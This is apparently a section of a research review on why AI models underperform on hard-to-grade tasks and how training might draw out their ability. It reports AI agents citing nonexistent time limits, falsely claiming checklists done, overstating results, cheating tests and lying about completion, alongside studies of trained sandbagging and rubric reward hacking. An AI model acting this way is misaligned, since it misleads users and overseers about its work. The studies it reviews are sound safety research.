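### How much prompts and reviewers helped

Greenblatt tried instructing Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly and not stop early, but it often did not follow the instructions. A checklist to complete before stopping helped somewhat, and a second model that reviewed the work helped more. But when the reviewer found something missing, the first model sometimes cited nonexistent time limits as an excuse. He then set up the software so that the model could stop only after stating that it had completed the checklist, but the statement was sometimes false. Having a planning model split the job into smaller tasks and add new ones for whatever was missing also helped.

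Where the problems were worst, he estimates that measures he tailored to them solved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of a related one. These figures are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the models could do much better work than they did by default. It is less clear that this improvement is possible on a modest budget, because the measures depended on his own judgement, and he thinks a general-purpose version would have worked less well. His final setup also slowed the work and produced bloated results. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too long going through the steps.

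The reviewing models' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, because runs that cheated or overstated their results accomplished less but looked better. Reviewers caught more cheating when Greenblatt told them exactly what kind to look for, but that requires someone to know the kind in advance.

### Other explanations for his experience

Greenblatt expects far fewer of these problems in ordinary software work where a person stays closely involved. His tasks were unusually long and difficult as well as hard to check, so we can't tell from his experience which of these properties caused the problems. Some evidence points to length, since Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window, and Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, usually worked for longer before the problem appeared.

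He acknowledges that many of the failures may also reflect a lack of ability. A model that relaxes a constraint, for example, may not have understood it. Inability is a poor explanation when the model describes a flaw as soon as he asks, unless his question gave the answer away. He once asked a model to look for issues when there were none, and it repeatedly asked which issue he had in mind, so a model can treat such a question as a hint that something is wrong.

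Long tasks also give random errors more chances to occur. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 independent steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) argues that AI systems often behave badly because their actions are not consistent with any goal, rather than because they consistently pursue a wrong one. It divides a model's error into two parts:

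$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is a tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a memo deserves 6 out of 10. A model that always gives it 8 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4 and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that gives it 4 half the time and 8 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its average squared error is also 4, but its error-incoherence is 1.

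Random error could explain why Opus 4.5 missed a step in a long job, but it does not easily explain why its reports so often claimed more than the model had done. A model that made only random mistakes would sometimes report a finished job as unfinished. Greenblatt describes no such cases, although a user might not notice or remember them. Someone could check for a bias towards overstatement by giving a model the same job 20 times and counting how often its report overstated or understated the result. Even a clear bias would not prove that the model had a goal, since consistently misunderstanding the task would also produce that bias.

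### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

Developers have measured a related behaviour by giving models impossible coding tasks, where the right response is to report that the task can't be done. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples. Greenblatt gives a cheating rate of about 20% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview when testers had clearly told it not to cheat, which he says is similar to earlier models.

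These rates can't be used to rank the models. The first counts attempts to cheat, the second counts false reports, and the third comes from tests with an explicit instruction not to cheat. Both companies have since released newer models.

The rates show that models falsely claim success outside one user's unusual projects. Inability explains why a model fails an impossible task, but not why it reports success. Random slips are also unlikely to explain rates this high.

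However, these results are only indirect evidence about fuzzy work. On an impossible task, better elicitation can improve only the honesty of the report, so the rates do not measure a gap in the quality of the work. The testers could count the false reports because they knew the task was impossible, and nobody has that certainty about a strategy memo. A model might be more honest about a memo, because there is no test to cheat, or less honest, because training on memos seldom exposed a false claim, and the coding results don't show which.

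### Code that passes its tests but fails review

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human judgement of the same code in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's code passed the original programmers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the researchers estimated that these would still need 26 minutes of work each on average.

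Fourteen of the 15 submissions did not include adequate tests of their own. This shared fault looks much more like a bias than like chance, though 15 submissions from one model is a small sample. Chance alone could explain a high overall failure rate, because each submission had to meet five requirements. If a model met each one 80% of the time, independently, only a third of its submissions would meet all five, but the failures would be spread across the requirements.

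METR (2026) ran a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches covered 95 problems and came from five models, the most recent being GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

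METR used that figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. For example, if they approved 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score was 34/68, or 50%. After this correction, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the difference was 35 points, so a study that had no human patches for comparison would have made the models look considerably worse. The difference may have grown over time, but METR considers the evidence for this weak, and the trend is not statistically significant among the leading models alone.

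Only part of the difference is a matter of judgement. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but they rejected others because the code did not fix the problem or broke something else. Better tests might have caught those faults. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, because tests written for one particular fix may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this among patches that had failed and found it in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

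The two studies fit the idea that training has improved what tests measure more than what reviewers judge, but they do not show how much better the models' code could have been. The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer commented on it. METR says in the 2026 study that it is not claiming a limit on the models' ability and that better prompting could probably solve many of the remaining problems with code quality. In the 2025 study, it suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples might help. Neither study tested these suggestions. A follow-up could give half of the runs the project's style guide and a few accepted patches, then ask the same maintainers to review both sets without knowing which was which.

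METR notes that large, mature projects like the two in its 2025 study have higher standards for documentation and testing than many other projects, so code that falls short in them might be good enough elsewhere.

### Two attempts at open-ended research

Research takes more judgement than writing a small code patch. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude had six days to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 for its running costs and a further budget for experiments. It worked through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer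 and manage copies of itself.

The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. One got 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering without help, debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But when those ideas ran into difficulties, the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

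Some evidence suggests that the model had ability it did not use. Both runs spent less than half of the $3,000, even though the agents could see how much was left and had been encouraged to use it. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed each draft. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better study. However, both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewing copy recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

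Other evidence suggests a lack of ability. In trial runs, the agents settled on an approach too early, and they still did so after the researchers told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, revise the agents' software and instructions, with little success. They repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent program, Codex. That run used up the $3,000 in just over two days and had most of the same failings, so unspent money can't fully explain them.

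More computation did help with literature reviews and writing, which Kirgis and colleagues found much worse in trial runs that used Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode. Turning the mode on is an easy form of elicitation, and it improved the papers without bringing them near the standard for publication. The researchers tried only prompts, settings and agent software, not fine-tuning, so the study can't rule out an ability that only training would bring out. But for the methods they did try, a lack of skill at rescuing failed studies seems to explain the results better than a lack of effort.

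Similar failings appeared in all five runs, including the trials, so chance is not a good explanation. But the early stopping may have little to do with fuzziness. Kirgis and colleagues mention PostTrainBench, in which agents train small models to raise a measured score. GPT-5.5 stopped early there too, and the testers had to prompt it to continue.

The study also found much less misrepresentation than Greenblatt's account would suggest. The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive early claims when the results did not support them. Copies of the model working on parts of the project made up or misrepresented a result five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the problem each time. The difference from Greenblatt's account could be due to those instructions, or to Opus 4.8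 being newer than the models Greenblatt used.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which could have made them less open to a different approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not simply report that they had made no progress. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or sound reasoning.

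### Fiction before and after fine-tuning

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared short passages of literary prose from prompted and fine-tuned models, and had experts judge both. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and asked them to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage's content.

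The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the list, leaving out the original passages on which the writing tasks were based. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage in a share $p$ of the pairs, the ratio is

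$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. The expert readers' ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted passages therefore means that they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, not one time in eight. In the table, the shares for prompted models come from this formula, and the researchers report the shares for fine-tuned ones.

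| Readers and question | AI passage chosen, prompted models | AI passage chosen, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. After fine-tuning, the share of comparisons in which experts thought the model's passage was better written rose by about 31 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence here that a model could do better on fuzzy tasks than it did with ordinary prompting. If a little training was enough to overcome the weakness of the prompted passages, inability can't explain it. Errors building up over a long task can't explain it either, because the passages were short.

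The 31 points are only a rough measure of the gap, because some of the difference may be due to the choice of model or author. The prompted passages came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones all came from GPT-4o imitating 30. Each fine-tuned model also wrote only one passage. When the researchers compared results author by author, with both groups of readers combined, the preference for AI writing rose with fine-tuning for 24 of the 30 authors on quality and 29 on style. A better design would have GPT-4o write several passages for each author before and after fine-tuning. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones might write better from a prompt alone.

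It is also uncertain how much the training taught GPT-4o new skill and how much it elicited skill the model already had. Imitations of authors with more published work were not noticeably better, which suggests that GPT-4o already had much of the skill and only needed training to bring it out. But each model trained on books by the author it was to imitate. A novel of 50,000 to 80,000 words provides between 80 and 320 training passages, so a prolific author's books could supply more than the 1,000 demonstrations that one definition of capability allows.

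The price was low because the books already existed. No comparable collection of excellent strategy memos or research proposals can be bought for a few hundred dollars. The passages also did not test whether a model can construct a plot or a sound argument.

Fine-tuning seems to have improved the writing partly by removing stylistic habits. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages that the detector flagged, and clichés accounted for some of this effect. The prompted models may have been able to write better prose than their usual style showed.

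General readers did not share the experts' dislike of that style and preferred the prompted models' passages to the human ones on quality. However, they hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The experts scored 0.41. Bowkis and colleagues assume that people can provide a reliable training signal for writing, but for literary prose that seems to depend on who the people are. Training on these general readers' choices would have rewarded the prompted models for prose that experts thought was worse than the human writers'. This may not be a mistake, since most customers are general readers, but it would leave a gap in quality by the experts' standard.

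### Variety that training reduces and prompts restore

Preference training can also narrow the range of a model's answers, which researchers call mode collapse. A model may then tell nearly the same joke each time someone asks for one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) attributes much of this to human raters, who tend to favour familiar text.

A small calculation shows how a slight preference for the familiar can have a large effect. Suppose that raters add $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to the score of an answer $y$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the model before preference training, and that the answers are otherwise equally good. With the usual penalty for drifting from that model, weighted by $\beta$, the trained model's probabilities settle at

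$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

If the original model told one joke 60% of the time and an equally funny one 40% of the time, the trained model would tell the first 77% of the time with $\alpha = 2\beta$ and 98% with $\alpha = 9\beta$.

The remedy needs no training, only a prompt that asks for several answers at once with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues found that this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as asking directly. The model could evidently still produce the other answers when prompted differently.

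Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for many answers at once and found that the method did about as well or slightly worse. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage score was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. For a small Llama model, the scores were 92.4% and 93.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a list, which is even simpler.

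*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers can be less varied than the human text they are meant to match (mode collapse) or more varied, depending on the model and the data. Supervised fine-tuning moved the variety closer to the human level in both cases.

Variety among drafts can improve the final result when someone picks the best one, even if it doesn't raise their average quality. If the quality of five drafts is independent and normally distributed, the best will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average. If training has made the drafts so alike that their quality has a correlation of 0.9, the best will be only about 0.37 above it. A user who asks for more varied drafts could therefore get a noticeably better story from the same model, but only if they can tell which draft is best.

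## Whether training can draw out work that no one can reliably grade

Most training, like choosing the best of several drafts, requires someone who can recognise better work. Researchers have tried to get around this by training on a weaker model's labels, using no labels at all, improving the graders, or training on checkable tasks and hoping that the improvement carries over to other tasks. Nearly all their experiments use tasks with answer keys, which they hide during training and use afterwards to score the result. This shows whether a method worked, but it also means the tasks differ from ones like writing a strategy memo, which have no answer key.

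### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak model's labels can bring out the abilities of a much stronger one. They meant this as a stand-in for people supervising models that surpass them. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. To estimate the best that the larger model could do, they fine-tuned another copy on correct answers. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

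$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% after training on correct answers but 75% after training on the small model's labels. The PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. If the small model scored 88%, and the large model scored 90% with correct answers and 89% with the small model's labels, the PGR would also be 0.5, although only one point would be left to gain. Researchers need an answer key to calculate any of these scores.

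The larger models, from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language classification tasks, the PGR was often above 50% for the largest models. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. The results were worst for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where the PGR was usually about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to a fuzzy one. Its answer key consisted of people's choices, so a higher PGR would have shown closer agreement with the raters, who might have been wrong.

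Some simple changes helped. One rewarded the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No change that Burns and colleagues tried worked on every kind of task. They give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models may be very good at imitating human mistakes, because they learn from human writing, whereas the large models in these experiments had not learned to imitate smaller ones in pretraining. The pretraining data also probably included questions similar to those in the tasks, which could have made the abilities easier to bring out.

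*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied models with a known hidden ability. The researchers trained each model to perform well when its prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good performance without the password. For coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level, but not to their full performance, however many demonstrations they received.

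Reinforcement learning also worked on many tasks when the researchers could mark answers right or wrong, but only if the locked model already gave some good answers. It failed when the model produced random text by default, because there were no good answers to reinforce.

The fuzziest task was explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. Fine-tuning on good explanations improved the models but left them well short of their performance with the password. Demonstrations from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate restored nearly all of that performance. A good demonstration may therefore be less useful if its style is hard for the model to follow. Even this task had a kind of answer key, since an explanation counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to a stored one.

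Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities that are hidden naturally may be harder to bring out. They had trained the locked models directly on the good behaviour, which probably made that behaviour easier to recover than an ability a model had never practised in full.

### Weak supervision of models that sandbag

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues, used models with hidden abilities and supervisors too weak to check their work reliably. The details and figures here come from The Decoder's news report *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally…* A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to sandbag when instructed to, giving plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time on olympiad mathematics, advanced science questions and competitive programming.

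A blue team then tried to restore the model's performance. The team could use GPT-4o-mini, the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B and ten verified answers for supervision. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could train the model to resist them.

| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on answers at Llama 3.1-8B's level | 40% in mathematics |
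| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Little or nothing in almost every run |
| Fine-tuning on weak answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |

Reinforcement learning failed in different ways depending on the source of the reward. When a weak model graded the answers, the sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that the grader accepted, so its reward rose but its accuracy did not. With the ten verified answers, the grading was reliable, but the model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

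Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could help by making correct attempts more common. If a model answers correctly in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a correct one only about 8% of the time. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 30%, that figure rises to 94%. Weak demonstrations can therefore help without teaching the model to solve the problems, as long as they make it attempt them honestly often enough for reinforcement learning to have something to reward. The Decoder reports that fine-tuning also weakened one model's learned ability to deceive its grader.

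The method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. The tasks were also short. The red team produced the sandbagging by narrow fine-tuning, so it may have been easier to remove than sandbagging that arose on its own.

Reinforcement learning with a weak grader probably also fails on models that are not sandbagging. Any model that can write convincing wrong answers may learn to do so if the grader rewards them. An ordinary model makes many honest attempts from the start, which gives training more good work to reinforce, but this helps only if the grader can recognise that work.

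The success with weak demonstrations may carry over less well to fuzzy tasks such as writing strategy memos. GPT-4o-mini's answers were useful because they were better than the sandbagging model's deliberately wrong ones. A leading model probably already writes better strategy memos than GPT-4o-mini, so training it to imitate GPT-4o-mini could make its memos worse. The sandbagging model also had the complete skill already, and training only had to stop it from suppressing that skill. A model that has never had useful feedback on its memos may have only parts of the skill needed to write good ones.

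The result with ten verified answers is more encouraging for ordinary underelicitation, because a company can afford ten excellent memos, and fine-tuning on good novels did improve GPT-4o's fiction. But Ryd and colleagues could tell whether the model had improved or had only learned to fool the grader because they had the answers to the mathematics problems. With memos, they would have seen the grader's scores rise in both cases.

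### Training without labels

If a model already understands a concept well, its own judgements might be better labels than a weak supervisor's. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization, which fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels that it generates itself. It searches for labels that fit together, using the score

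$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - I$$

where $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, $I$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. For example, if the labels say that honesty is less harmful than lying, the model can easily predict that they will also say that writing correct code is less harmful than cheating its tests. With four labels that the model predicts with 90% probability each, the sum is −0.42. At 50% each, it falls to −2.77.

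The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely based on the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. The contradiction count prevents trivial solutions, such as labeling answer A better than B and B better than A.

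The table compares models fine-tuned on different labels. Except in the last column, people or GPT-4o provided them.

| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
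| Predicting a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels were correct answers for every task except choosing the better answer, where they were ordinary human judgements. On that task, the model's own labels gave the best result. But each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. Some of the 2.5-point advantage may therefore come from avoiding individual raters' random errors, which paying for more ratings could also have reduced. On the blogger task, the people Wen and colleagues recruited were right only 60% of the time, so the method recovered an ability that those people could not have supervised well.

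Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a reward model trained on the pretrained model's own labels, and the other from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. They did about equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. This fits the idea that human supervision is least reliable on fuzzy tasks, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for crisp reasoning. However, another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the higher chat scores may partly reflect that model's biases.

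*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats internal coherence maximization, debate and repeated self-labelling as ways of finding behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability. Since pretraining fits the model to a vast amount of data, an answer that is consistent with everything else the model would say is more likely to be right. But false ideas can also be coherent, and a model's judgements of memos may be just as consistent with one another if they track how authoritative the memos seem rather than how well reasoned they are.

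Wen and colleagues showed a simple version of this problem with pairs of poems, defining the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to discover this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. A company's unusual but sensible standard for a good memo could be just as hard to discover without examples.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests make such methods look too reliable. They tried methods that use no labels or train on easy, labelled examples, and none did well on the paper's three challenges.

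Methods for drawing out correct answers can pick up on a feature that is more salient to the model than truth. Canavan and colleagues took mathematical problems with one right and one wrong solution, then added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points, whereas changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than 2 points for most of them. On a set of political claims, nearly all the methods sorted statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true. On fuzzy tasks, a memo's confidence or length could mislead these methods in the same way.

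The training examples may also be very unbalanced. To test this, the researchers used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Each method's score was the probability that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that scores were already low with balanced examples, partly because features such as length were misleading. Research proposals could have a similar problem, since very good ones are rare.

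The remaining challenge is handling questions that have no definite answer or that the model can't answer. The researchers mixed mathematical solutions with statements of political values, hoping that the methods would give high confidence to their labels for the mathematics and low confidence to those for the values. The methods often gave about the same confidence to both, and one labelled all the politically liberal statements as correct. This is a serious weakness for fuzzy work, where a good adviser should say when the evidence does not settle a question.

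Canavan and colleagues used fairly small models and did not test any fine-tuning methods, so their results don't directly refute those of Wen and colleagues. They did test a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tried combining several predictors, and combining unlabelled data with easy labelled examples, which helped in some cases but not reliably. More broadly, they worry that a failure might go unnoticed until it caused serious harm, because these methods are most useful where nobody has the answers.

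### Rubrics and model judges

Developers can also try to make the grader better. A common approach is to write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each request and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward. If every criterion is something desirable, it is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

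where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rubric for the review of the spam-filter plan gives 5 points for noticing the mismatched test sets and 4 for other useful comments. A review that makes the other comments but misses the flaw should score 4/9, or 0.44. If the judge awards the 5 points for a vague remark about making the evaluation more rigorous, adding one raises the score to 1, and training will encourage such remarks.

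Model judges also have biases, as human raters do. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for long answers among them and notes that training can raise the scores a judge gives through such biases alone.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much this happens on open-ended medical and scientific questions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but the small model never trained on the panel's grades. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the judge had just started giving credit for were rejected by all three panel models.

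With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The reward from GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end.

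So rubrics can produce real gains on open-ended work, and a better judge makes those gains larger and more lasting. The two judges made similar kinds of errors, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. In about a third of the errors, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it treated something the answer implied or left out as if it had been stated. In the rest, it accepted something related but not specific enough.

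Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without a stronger judge, when training should stop. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. This signal would not reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it only tracks how well the model has learned to satisfy the rubric.

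Flaws in the rubrics mattered even with the stronger judge. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers when grading with the rubric, but preferred its answers from before training when judging overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded mentioning things, which encouraged longer answers with more claims. Their evidence is a correlation, and both sets of judgements came from language models, so human experts might disagree with both.

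Two newer methods try to reduce rubric hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on a fixed template. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training begins. If the full rubric doesn't cover a fault, such as a memo's failure to consider the strongest alternative, leaving out criteria can't help, but repairing the rubric could if the repair process finds the omission.

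Neither approach removes the need for a trusted judge. *Rubric Dropout*, for example, measures hacking as the difference between the training judge's score and that of a stronger model from another company. This is a sensible way to find the weaker judge's mistakes, but it would miss any bias the two judges share.

### Decomposition and debate

People may be able to judge parts of a task that is too hard to judge as a whole. Someone reviewing the spam-filter plan could ask separately whether the labels are reliable, whether both filters are tested on the same messages and whether the project is worth doing, then use the answers to help judge the whole plan. In AI debate, two models argue about an answer, and a judge may need to decide only one disputed step on which the argument depends. A claim about the test sets would be easy to settle, because one model could quote the relevant lines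 of the plan.

Bowkis and colleagues object that many of the smaller questions will still need judgement. Separating out the question of whether the spam-filter project is worth doing doesn't make it easier to answer. Experts may disagree about the parts as much as they did about the whole, whereas existing proposals assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition would still help if the parts were easier to judge than the original task, but say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

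They also object that it may be hard to combine the answers, because errors in different parts can have the same source. Suppose that the odds that a new model is safe start out even, and that each of ten studies, taken alone, would double them. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten rely on the same untested assumption and together are worth no more than one, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. A judge could evaluate every study correctly and still be far too confident about the conclusion.

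This objection is strongest for conclusions that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as an overall assessment of a model's safety. It is weaker for tasks like the plan review, where a single flaw can decide the outcome. Decomposition and debate therefore seem more likely to help models find serious errors than to help them weigh a lot of mixed evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest making the evidence easier to combine by having an AI agent condense a large collection of papers into a few new studies. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from those studies. People would have less to read, and the score would not depend on anyone's opinion. But if the original papers shared a mistaken assumption, an agent could score well by preserving it.

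The same paper proposes tests in which one team hides errors in a collection of research for another to find. The tests would show how much a method helps, because the first team would know where the errors were.

### Transfer from checkable tasks

Developers might not need to grade fuzzy work if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a February 2026 interview that reinforcement learning on an ever broader set of mostly verifiable tasks will generalise to other domains. They credit human feedback for the models' good writing, and they doubt that training on mostly verifiable tasks will work for tasks that people judge badly.

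Their main reply is that nobody can confirm the transfer if nobody can score the target task. They give the example of an agent meant to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers can't easily grade the design, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent might learn a lot about what drives a model's behaviour, and so design better experiments. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent might only learn to predict the results of bad tests, and its training score would look just as good.

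This reply is about what developers can know, so it doesn't show that transfer fails. It also matters less for most professional work than for alignment research. Experts can judge a sample of legal opinions or strategy memos, even if paying them to grade every attempt in training would be too expensive. If the model's sampled work improved after training on mathematics and code alone, that would be good evidence of transfer. Where no expert is reliable, developers would need either a theory that predicts when skills transfer or a better way to evaluate the target task.

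The available evidence is mixed, and it mostly concerns transfer between tasks that both have answer keys. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model's coding and mathematical abilities, training on either subject improved its performance on both, even when each subject had its own password. By contrast, in the auditing game described earlier, training the model Oak on other tests did not restore its performance on hacking challenges. Training the password-locked models on subjects that had never been locked was also not very effective. The successful transfers may therefore have depended on how the researchers had hidden the abilities together.

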